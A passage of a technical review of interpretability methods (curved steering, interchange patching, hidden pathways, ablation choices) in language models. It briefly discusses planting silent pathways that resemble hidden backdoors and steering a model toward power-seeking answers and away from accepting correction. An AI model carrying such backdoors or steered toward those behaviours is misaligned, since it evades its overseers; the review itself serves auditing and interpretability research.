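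The learned path looks far better on weekdays and months, but this comparison is also mismatched. The learned path replaces all 4,096 entries of the activation, and every version that Oozeer and colleagues trained in the 64-dimensional space failed to steer the model. The obvious control would be a straight line through the full space, which they leave for future work.

Their check on the encoder has the same gap. For weekdays, they also computed the metric exactly by differentiating through the rest of the model. The resulting path differed from the learned one by only 0.2% of the distance between its endpoints, but the two would agree just as well if both had stayed close to a straight line.

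### Curvature under control

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) bend the path differently in *Curveball Steering*. They expand each activation to include products of two or three of its entries, find principal components in this larger space (polynomial kernel PCA), and take a step of length $\alpha$ there in the direction from one group's mean to the other's. Converting the result back to an activation gives a curved path. They then add back, unchanged, the part of the original activation that the components don't capture.

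They compared straight and curved steering on artificial data. Two groups of points lay on separate patches of a sphere of radius $10/\kappa$, placed in 512 dimensions, with $\kappa$ set between 0.1 and 20 to vary the curvature. The two methods did about equally well when $\kappa$ was below about 2. Above about 8, straight steering pushed points far off the surface. Above 10, curved steering deviated from the surface by about a third as much as straight steering.

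Increasing the curvature also makes the same $\alpha$ a much larger step relative to the sphere, because the radius at $\kappa = 20$ is 200 times smaller than at $\kappa = 0.1$. And $\alpha$ measures distance in the expanded space for one method and in ordinary activation space for the other, so equal values may not give displacements of equal length. The test shows that straight steering fails when steps are large compared with the radius, but the thresholds of 2 and 8 are specific to this set-up.

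Results on two small language models were mixed. In Llama-3.2-1B, curved steering raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering, but it did slightly worse on accepting correction. In Phi-3.5-mini, curved steering did better on all four multiple-choice behaviours, but straight steering had effects of only 0.6 to 2.9 points, so the straight baseline may not have been working properly. On tones such as humour and rudeness, curved steering did better than straight steering in three of eight comparisons, worse in four and the same in one.

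### Distance along the curve and locality

On a curve, the path is longer than the displacement $\delta$. For a turn of $\theta$ radians on a circle of radius $R$, the path has length $R\theta$ and the displacement has length $2R\sin(\theta/2)$. The path is 0.1% longer than the displacement at 10°, 11% longer at 90° and 57% longer at 180°. A straight step of length $s$ along the tangent ends about $s^2/2R$ from the circle, so halving the step cuts that distance to about a quarter. For an intervention that is small relative to $R$, it makes almost no difference whether the path follows the curve or a straight line.

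For longer moves, distance along the curve can be a better measure of how far a concept has changed than straight-line distance. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance between pairs of activations both ways and compared each with the corresponding distance along the curve of natural outputs. Across the four tasks, the correlations were 0.89 to 0.999 for distance along the activation curve and 0.36 to 0.89 for straight-line distance.

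Equal steps along a curve needn't give equal displacements. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators, makes this explicit. A learned function $e$ assigns the activation a coordinate on the curve, and the displacement for a strength of $\alpha$ is

$$\delta = s\big(e(h)+\alpha\big) - s\big(e(h)\big).$$

If $s$ is a straight line, this reduces to the usual fixed vector times $\alpha$. Otherwise both the length and direction of $\delta$ depend on where the activation starts. In Curveball Steering, for instance, the same $\alpha$ produced displacements of widely varying lengths.

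An intervention of this kind can be natural without being local. The derivative at Monday can't predict what the model does at Thursday, even if every activation on the way is ordinary. But the derivative at each point along the curve can still describe the effect of a short step from there, and adding up these effects gives the total change. Averaging gradients in attribution patching works similarly, except that it takes the gradients at blends of two activations instead of at points on the curve.

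Whether points on a fitted curve are more natural depends on how densely the data cover the curve. The curve for ages is fitted through 91 averages, but the one for weekdays is fitted through only seven. No question in the task has an answer halfway between Monday and Tuesday, so most of the weekday loop is interpolation. Oozeer and colleagues describe their data as finite and clustered, and claim only that a smooth shape is a useful approximation.

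### What it takes to fit a curve

Manifold Steering needs labelled examples and a known order, and each curve applies to one concept at one layer. For weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the curve to 49 prompts. Oozeer and colleagues used 1,029 weekday prompts, which were 21 paraphrases of each of the same 49 facts. Their exact metric took about three minutes to compute on a graphics processor for each pair of days, and the learned substitute took 30 seconds. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per dataset, and their method has to convert every generated token's activation to the expanded space and back.

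Most of the evidence also comes from concepts whose shape was already known. The answers in these tasks are the concept's own values, so a single next-token distribution shows where the model is on the curve. Refusal and sycophancy have no such list of values and appear over many tokens, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of these behaviours can be inferred from outputs in the same way. Raval and colleagues applied a curved method to behaviours without a known order, but they could not check their curves against an independently known shape.

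## What leaving the natural distribution does to a causal claim

Capping a projection, limiting a step to an ellipsoid and following a fitted curve all keep activations close to ones the model produces by itself. This takes extra work, which pays off only if an unnatural activation is worse evidence than a natural one. The argument that it is worse has four steps:

1. A researcher changes an activation to learn how the model works on ordinary inputs.
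2. The change often produces an activation that no ordinary input would produce.
3. Such an activation can switch on a pathway through the later layers that ordinary inputs never use.
4. The model can then give the predicted answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

The first premise concerns the researcher's purpose and doesn't hold for everyone who steers a model. Where it holds, the researcher must also say what counts as changing the variable of interest. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show that a causal model makes testable predictions only once we specify which real actions count as which interventions. If we accept that an intervention changed "the position of the name" only when the output changes as predicted, no experiment can refute the prediction. Methods that search for a direction by optimising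 for the predicted output come close to this circular reasoning, although testing the direction on new prompts helps.

### Swapping coordinates between natural activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove a version of the second premise. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Two of them are $c + (r, 0)$ and $c + (0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from the former and the second from the latter gives $c + (r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

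$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}.$$

The patched point is 41% further out than any natural one, although both of its coordinates are natural values.

In general, a set is safe under every such swap only if it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take, because patching in one coordinate at a time can produce any combination. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property.

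The proof shows that swapping coordinates between some pairs of activations produces a point outside the natural distribution, but not how often this happens. If we draw both points uniformly from the disc, only about 9% of swaps land outside it. On a sphere in 4,096 dimensions, swapping half the coordinates between two random points usually changes the distance from the centre by less than 1%. Correlated coordinates are a bigger problem, as they are for activation capping. Replacing the whole vector avoids the problem at that layer and position, but the new vector may not fit the activations at other positions.

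Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations:

- Mean-difference patching is steering with a difference-of-means vector.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces the activation with its reconstruction.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions such that replacing only the activation's component along them, with the component from another prompt, changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

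The first two tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the third repeated an earlier DAS experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters. All three measured the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the distance between intervened and natural activations was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues point out that this shows the activations shifted, but not that the shift was harmful.

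The autoencoder's shift is reconstruction error, which a researcher can remove from an experiment. If $D$ holds the dictionary directions and an edit changes the features from $z$ to $z'$, one can add only the difference:

$$h \leftarrow h + D(z' - z).$$

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) recommends this form because it separates the effect of the edit from the effect of the reconstruction. It also notes that the result may still lie outside the natural distribution.

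### Divergence that later layers ignore

An unnatural activation is harmless if the rest of the network processes it like a natural one. The simplest case is a displacement $\delta$ in the null space of the next weight matrix $W$, so $W\delta = 0$ and $W(h+\delta) = Wh$. Grant and colleagues extend this to any function $\psi$, such as all the remaining layers together. A displacement is in the behavioural null space if $\psi(h+\delta) = \psi(h)$ for every activation $h$ under consideration.

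Null spaces are common inside feedforward layers. In GPT-2 Small, each layer's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so changes to the hidden values along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found no direction in the residual stream late in the same model that all the later components ignore. A change to the residual stream can therefore be only approximately harmless, as on an activation plateau, and how harmless it is depends on its size.

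Divergence can also be harmless even in a direction that affects the answer. Suppose later layers depend only on the sign of a variable x, and on natural inputs x is near 1 when a second variable y is low and near 5 when y is high. Setting x to 1 when y is high creates a combination that never occurs on natural inputs, but the behaviour doesn't change because x is still positive.

Knowing that activations lie on a curve also doesn't establish which departures from it matter. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The activations for numbers lie on a curve, but the model compares them using one direction for each number. Moving the activations within the plane spanned by these two directions changed the model's answers predictably. For this task, leaving the curve needn't interfere with the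 comparison.

### How an unused unit can produce the right answer

Grant and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a small circuit. It reads four numbers and has three units:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The circuit outputs A if the sum of the units is positive and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class means is $v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

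| Activation | $h$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, plus $v$ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, plus $v$ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Adding $v$ turns both B activations into A, as intended. But the first changes entirely through $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural input. Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway, and they call divergence pernicious when it activates one.

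A smaller coefficient avoids the hidden pathway in the second case but not in the first. In the second case, $u_1$ responds to any positive $\alpha$ and $u_3$ responds only above $\alpha = 4/3$, so a push below that threshold uses a unit that natural inputs also use. In the first case, $u_3$ switches on at $\alpha = 2/3$, before either of the other units, so every push that changes the answer uses the hidden pathway, and reducing $\alpha$ below $2/3$ removes the effect altogether.

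Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the steered activation back onto the set of weighted averages of natural A activations. In this circuit, doing so deactivates the hidden unit and returns the answer to B. They take this as confirmation that divergence caused the original effect. However, an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. Here the projected point is the mean of class A, which the circuit classifies as B. The same projection also cancels the effect in the second case, where no hidden unit was active.

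A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. They extend the circuit with a third answer, C, that depends on a separate context signal. On natural activations, C wins only when the signal exceeds 1.25. After the intervention on the first B activation, a signal of 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only weak signals would see the expected A every time and miss the change.

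### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues had earlier described how patching along a single direction can activate a silent route. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output ignores the first entry, the second is always zero, and the third carries the signal. Patching along a unit direction $u$ means

$$h \leftarrow h + \big((h_{\text{source}} - h)\cdot u\big)\,u.$$

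Let the target input be 1 and the source input 5. Patching the third entry gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives (3, 2, 1) and again an output of 5. Neither activation is natural, but the first is an unnatural combination involving an entry that the output ignores. In the second, the patch uses variation in the ignored entry to change the silent one.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and ends with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right completion is the name that appears only once, here Mary. They used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one inside a feedforward layer and one in the residual stream. A 100% reduction in the logit difference would make the two names' logits equal on average.

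| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feedforward: same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feedforward: whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

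For the residual stream, "null space" means directions that don't affect the three attention heads most responsible for copying the name. Patching the whole feedforward activation transfers all its information about the order of the names, yet it made the model slightly more confident in its original answer. The learned direction therefore had an effect that the natural activation doesn't have. The residual-stream direction passes the same checks.

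Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may well have a null-space part. In their example, removing the null-space part of the toy network's third entry cuts its effect to 20%.

That figure depends on the length of the remaining vector. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length of 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch along the direction it spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1 and restores the full effect. This removes Wu and colleagues' objection, although they state that rescaling would strengthen it. Rescaling also restores the full effect for the misleading direction, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore can't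 show whether the test separates faithful directions from misleading ones.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Finding a direction that switches 4.2% of answers hardly counts as finding the variable. Makelov and colleagues had already argued, however, that several components share this signal and that three such effects together would switch the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues expect such a direction to work only for that pair.

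### Pulling interventions towards natural activations

Grant and colleagues try to reduce divergence while DAS is learning its directions. For each intervention, they collect natural activations that have the variable values the patched one is supposed to have, and average them to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. (CL stands for "counterfactual latent".) They then add a weighted penalty to the usual objective:

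$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\|_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}}),$$

where $\hat h$ is the patched activation. On the 7-billion-parameter model, small weights lowered the earth mover's distance without reducing the share of interventions that gave the predicted answer.

Another version of the loss applies only to the learned causal directions. On artificial data with ten classes, training on this loss alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and nearly all interventions still succeeded. The directions also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Over 30 training runs, a larger distance correlated with lower accuracy on new classes ($R^2 = 0.73$). Those runs mixed three training objectives, so this correlation doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

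The penalty reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and Grant and colleagues say it lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out. The target is also an average, and in their small circuit, an intervention that reached the mean of class A would have failed.

### Planting hidden pathways in language models

In a real model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked through the wrong mechanism, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" and choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet".

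Each planted unit computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}(u\cdot x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later feedforward part and $u$ is a unit direction. The threshold $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u\cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. If an intervention pushes $u\cdot x$ one standard deviation past the threshold, the unit changes the logit difference by about 3.

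Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions and compared the results with the pathways on and off. They labelled an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it gave the predicted answer only with the pathways on. They then tested how well different measurements distinguished these from genuine successes, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

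On the pronoun task, the distance from the patched activation to its nearest natural neighbour scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. The distance to a plane fitted through nearby natural activations did equally badly. Scores below 0.5 mean that patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes in activation change the model's decision, whereas genuine successes often need larger ones.

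Looking only at successes therefore reverses the relationship. Over all interventions, the nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.53 to 0.84 at detecting decisions that came mostly from a planted pathway. The thresholds are also at most 0.8 standard deviations beyond the natural range, so a small push easily reaches the pathways. Natural hidden pathways might need larger pushes. Still, a short distance at the intervention site does not guarantee the right mechanism.

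### Testing what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, measures how much of the decision depends on unusual activity in later layers. It is label-free, in that it doesn't need to know which interventions used a planted pathway:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer as the intervention, and record each later feedforward unit's range from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile.
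2. Repeat the intervention, but force every unit to stay within its recorded range.
3. Measure how much of the logit difference disappears, and divide by the typical logit difference on ordinary prompts.

With $m$ for the logit difference after the intervention and $m_{\text{clamped}}$ for its value when the units stay in range, the formula is

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\;\text{sign}(m)\,(m - m_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |m|}.$$

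Divergence that later layers ignore scores zero. A second version first projects the activity in each later layer onto a plane through nearby natural activity, which can also catch unusual combinations of ordinary values. To test this, Liu and Chen built one family of pathways that keeps every unit within its natural range. The AUROC ranges below cover all four models and both tasks:

| Measurement | Pathways with out-of-range units | Pathways within range |
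|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Downstream test | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Downstream test with projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The scores in the first column are high partly because the test looks for exactly the activity that these pathways produce. They are also averages over separate set-ups. Pooling all of GPT-2's pronoun interventions lowers the downstream test's score to between 0.68 and 0.77. On the harder test, in the second column, the version with projection did fairly well on the Pythia models but was at chance for Qwen's pronouns.

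### Optimisation and hidden pathways

A search for directions that produce the predicted answer does not favor the model's usual mechanism over others that produce the same answer. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted out-of-range pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mostly from those pathways. On the "is" or "are" task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen.

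DAS directions trained on the unmodified models also activated the planted pathways, though the search could not have exploited them because those models did not contain them. Liu and Chen applied these directions at 0.2 to 4 times the normal patch, and on the pronoun task 31% to 77% of the successes came mostly from a planted pathway. A breakdown by multiplier would show whether keeping the multiplier close to 1 avoids the problem.

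On GPT-2, they also penalized later-layer activity far from the natural activity for the intended answer. On the pronoun task, this cut the share of DAS successes that relied on the planted pathways from 98.5–100% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS could find the model's own mechanism once the shortcut was penalized. The penalty failed when they barred DAS from the directions that carry most of the natural signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

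It is unclear how often this happens in models without planted pathways. For standard interventions, including whole-activation patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes depended substantially on out-of-range units. The exception was restricted DAS in Qwen, where about 30% of successes on the "is" or "are" task did so when Liu and Chen excluded the top one or four principal components. The 0.8% figure does not rule out wrong mechanisms that stay within range, because in models with planted pathways the same criterion caught at most 2.6% of those successes, compared with 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used out-of-range units.

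### Natural mechanism, capacity and control

Liu and Chen, like Grant and colleagues, stress that whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. "The model uses this direction to decide between *he* and *she*" is a claim about the natural mechanism, and a hidden pathway directly undermines it. Evidence for the claim has to show which pathway produced the answer as well as what the answer was. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers with causal claims should state the assumptions behind them, test at least one, and explain what changes if they fail. For an intervention on activations, one such assumption is that the later layers respond as they would to an ordinary input.

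A claim about what a model can do does not require the activation to be natural. If some activation makes a model produce dangerous instructions, the rest of the network can produce them from that state, however unnatural it is. This matters for safety because "natural" always refers to a sample of inputs. Liu and Chen's pathways are silent on the benchmark prompts, but another prompt might trigger them, as with a deliberately hidden backdoor. A search for silent pathways is therefore useful to an auditor looking for backdoors. Wu and colleagues also say that well-supported examples of the effect Makelov and colleagues describe would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

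But anyone who claims that a model has a capacity has to rule out that the intervention itself supplied the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues replaced the feedforward weights in their name experiment with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. The random layer had learned nothing, so the effect of such a direction is not evidence that a layer acquired a capacity in training. Even if the capacity is real, there may be no input that brings the model into the state that reveals it.

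An intervention meant for control should be judged by whether it changes the behaviour as intended and what side effects it has. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature can remain useful for control even when its mechanistic interpretation fails. They ask for comparisons with other control methods, and for tests of robustness and side effects. Varying the context in those tests is important because of dormant changes. A hidden pathway that does no harm on the test prompts may still change the answer on others.

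## Ablation: a change whose size the activation sets

Ablation, like steering, moves the activation, sometimes a long way. It can look safer than steering because nobody has to choose a coefficient and because removing something seems less likely to open a hidden pathway than adding something. But removing a unit direction $v$ moves the activation $h$ by $|h\cdot v|$, the length of its projection onto $v$. At any single token, this is the same as steering along $v$ with a coefficient of $-(h\cdot v)$. The coefficient depends on the activation, so it differs between tokens, inputs and directions.

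### Zero can be far from neutral

Suppose $v$ separates French text from English. Activations have length 300, and over a mixture of the two languages their projections onto $v$ average 40, with a standard deviation of 3. French tokens mostly have projections above 40, and English tokens below.

For a French token with a projection of 43, removing the direction subtracts 43, a relative dose of 0.14, and leaves a projection of zero, which is 13 standard deviations below the mean. Lower projections are associated with English, so the later layers may respond as if the text were extremely English. The researcher wanted to hide the language but may have steered the model towards English instead.

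Setting the projection to its mean $m$ avoids most of this:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot v - m)\,v.$$

For the same token, the edit now has a length of 3 and a dose of 0.01. In general, if the projections have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the researcher replaces them all with a constant $c$, the average squared length of the edit is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h\cdot v-c)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (m-c)^2.$$

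This is smallest at $c = m$. Here the typical edit is 3 for the mean and about 40 for zero.

Mean ablation doesn't make a smaller edit than zero ablation at every token. For example, a projection of 10 is closer to zero than to the mean of 40. The mean also depends on which tokens are averaged. If the languages form two tight clusters around 37 and 43, few natural activations have a projection of 40, though 40 is only 3 away from the center of either cluster.

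If a researcher removes $v$ after every block, the first edit removes everything the residual stream has accumulated along $v$, and each later edit removes only what the latest block wrote along $v$. The ablation as a whole can therefore be large even if the edit at a late layer is small.

### Four replacements for a component's output

The same issue arises when researchers ablate an entire attention head or feedforward part. Let $a$ be its output, $\mu$ the average output, and $V$ the variance summed over all entries. The four common methods are:

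| Method | Replacement for $a$ | Average squared edit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | $\|\mu\|_2^2 + V$ | What happens if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | $\mu$ | $V$ | What happens if it always writes its average? |
| Resample ablation | its output on another input | $2V$ | What happens if it processes an unrelated input? |
| Optimal ablation | the constant $a^*$ that does least damage | $\|a^*-\mu\|_2^2 + V$ | How well can the model do without the component's information? |

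If the average output has length 30 and outputs typically lie a distance of 10 from it, zero ablation changes the output by about 32, mean ablation by 10 and resample ablation by 14.

Ablations differ in whether the inserted output is natural, as well as in the length of the change. An output of zero may never occur on ordinary text, and it removes the constant part of the output, which later layers may depend on much as they depend on a fixed bias. The mean can also be a value that never occurs, and so can $a^*$. Resampling always inserts an output that the model produced on some input, but its combination with the activations from the current input may be new.

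Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that ablation can hurt a model both by deleting information it needs and by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, if a head copies the name "Mary" into the answer, replacing its output with one from a prompt about Alice removes support for "Mary" and adds support for "Alice". A study of how much the model depends on the head should count only the deletion.

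Their solution is to look for the constant that inserts as little misleading information as possible:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{loss when the output is } a \text{ on input } x\big].$$

The loss compares the ablated model's predictions with the original ones. In practice, gradient descent adjusts the constant, starting from the mean. No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss than the truly optimal constant. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average over the losses of different constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest of them.

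They tested this on GPT-2 Small with the task of choosing the right person's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. By their definitions, spoofing accounts for all of the difference, so most of the damage the usual methods measure would be an artefact of the replacement.

The results also agree well with those of counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a copy of the prompt with different names. The two prompts share nearly all their words, so the replacement is less likely to conflict with the rest of the network. Importance scores from counterfactual ablation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with those from optimal ablation, 0.83 with those from both mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 with those from zero ablation.

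The choice of replacement value matters even more when a researcher ablates most of the network to test whether a small circuit suffices. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits of 1,000 connections under each ablation method. With optimal constants for everything outside the circuit, the loss was 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling.

However, a constant fitted to keep the loss low can carry information about the task as a whole, such as that the next word should be a name, though not which name. The fitted constant may also keep the loss low through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk but think that a model is unlikely to have many such spare mechanisms, because they would waste capacity. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction through a random layer, which suggests that the risk depends on how much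 freedom the search has. Fitting one constant per component allows much less freedom than choosing a direction for every task, but a circuit experiment fits many constants at once.

Optimal ablation also shows that the smallest edit doesn't always do the least damage. Its average squared edit is at least as large as mean ablation's (see table), but its loss is lower.

### Fixed noise and a fitted constant

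Some methods corrupt a component without removing all its information. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, researchers added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, for example "Eiffel Tower". The noise had a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. The researchers then restored one part of the network at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

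Li and Janson replaced the noise with a fitted constant. The average probability of the right answer was 30.6% on the intact prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. Restoring the attention parts of layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 20% of the lost probability after noise and 43% after the constant. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7% after noise and 1.7% after the constant.

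The peak is higher partly because each constant was fitted to make the restored run as accurate as possible. But that fitting would also raise the values in the middle layers, so the low recovery there is good evidence that noise had exaggerated their role.

### When zero did less damage than the mean

Setting activations to zero can do less damage than setting them to their average. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed feature maps one after another from convolutional networks trained to classify small images. A feature map is a grid that records where in the image one learned pattern appears. Setting the maps to zero reduced accuracy significantly less than setting them to their average over the training set, so they used zero in their other experiments.

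This is probably because these networks apply ReLU, so zero is a common value that means the pattern is absent. The average is a faint response at every location, which may never occur on a real image. An attention head has no such default value, so in general it helps to look at the distribution of a component's outputs before choosing a replacement.

The choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zero ablation to study circuits for six tasks in five language models, and reached the same conclusions with mean ablation. Removing a task's circuit usually hurt performance on that task more than removing the same number of randomly chosen components of the same types. But removing a different task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. The average difference between the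 two was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy for circuits found with one attribution method and 5.4 for those found with another.

Removing random components of the same number and type can still make an edit of a different size. Components that an attribution method ranks highly may write longer vectors, in which case removing them moves the residual stream further than removing the random ones. Another task's circuit is probably a better control for edit size, because the same ranking method selected it.

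### Removing a fraction

Partial ablation brings back a coefficient, the fraction removed:

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda\,(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\lambda = 1$ the whole projection disappears. At $\lambda = 2$ the projection keeps its size but changes sign. Intermediate values allow the halving test for locality. If a full ablation is local, removing half the projection should have about half the effect.

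The fraction of the projection removed, $\lambda$, doesn't measure how natural the result is. In the language example, the French token's projection started at 43 and reached the mean of 40 at $\lambda = 0.07$. At $\lambda = 0.21$ it had fallen to 34, two standard deviations below the mean. Most values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 therefore give projections outside the range that ordinary text produces. Removing a fraction of the deviation from the mean instead, $\lambda(h\cdot v-m)v$, keeps the projection between its starting value and $m$ for every $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

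Partial ablation can also help find circuits. Li and Janson blend each connection's original value with its replacement, in proportions drawn at random between 0 and 1, and use the gradients at these blends to decide which connections to keep. With counterfactual replacements, this method found a circuit of 385 connections on the name task, 52% fewer than the smallest circuit of similar accuracy from an older search that ablates one connection at a time.

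### Ablation as a position between two natural values

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure an ablation against a specific contrast. They ask models whether statements are true or false, and pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts. A neuron has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$. Replacing $a$ with a value $r$ puts the neuron at

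$$\kappa = \frac{2(r-m)}{a-a'}.$$

So $\kappa = 1$ is the unchanged value, $0$ is the midpoint and $-1$ is the partner's value. This coordinate is the "dose" of the title. It differs from both the fraction removed and the relative dose $\eta$.

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Zeroing it on the true statement gives $\kappa = -5$, which moves it far past its value on the false one. Zeroing it on the false statement gives $\kappa = 5$, which exaggerates the signal already there. In both cases, the neuron signals "false" much more strongly than it does naturally.

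If the data contain equally many true and false statements, mean ablation puts the neuron at $\kappa = 0$ on average, but $|\kappa|$ reached 5.1 for individual pairs. Resampling from such data gives a $\kappa$ of roughly 1 or −1 with equal probability, since the donor statement is equally likely to be true or false.

Large values of $\kappa$ under mean ablation can be misleading, though, because they can result from a small contrast in the denominator. If a neuron's values in a pair are 5.5 and 5.3 and its overall mean is 5, mean ablation gives $\kappa = -4$ for the first statement but moves the neuron by only 0.5.

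In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that strongly influenced the verdict. Moving them to $\kappa = -1$ cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%. They then measured how the contributions of 81 later units changed across several values of $\kappa$, which is the most useful result for choosing a magnitude. They chose these units because their weights promote or suppress words about truth.

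Between $-1$ and $1$, each contribution was nearly linear in $\kappa$. Lines fitted at $-1$, 0 and 1 predicted the results at $\pm 0.5$ with a median error of 9% of the unit's range. Beyond $-1$, most responses levelled off. A swap between two natural values of one neuron can thus halve the model's margin and still affect later units almost linearly. The evidence comes from one task, and two intermediate points can't rule out other smooth curves.

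The slopes may also explain self-repair, the common finding that other components seem to compensate after an ablation. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these moved in the opposite direction to the ablated neurons. Many of the 52 already opposed the right verdict in the intact model. When the main signal weakens, their opposition weakens too, which looks like compensation even though no unit has switched on. The proportion of 52 in 68 depends on how the units were chosen, and other models or tasks could still contain components that do switch on.

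### Removing one part rescales the others

There is also a form of apparent compensation that involves no later unit at all. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by its RMS. If an ablation shortens the stream, this division makes every remaining contribution to the logits larger by the factor

$$g = \frac{\text{RMS before the ablation}}{\text{RMS after it}}.$$

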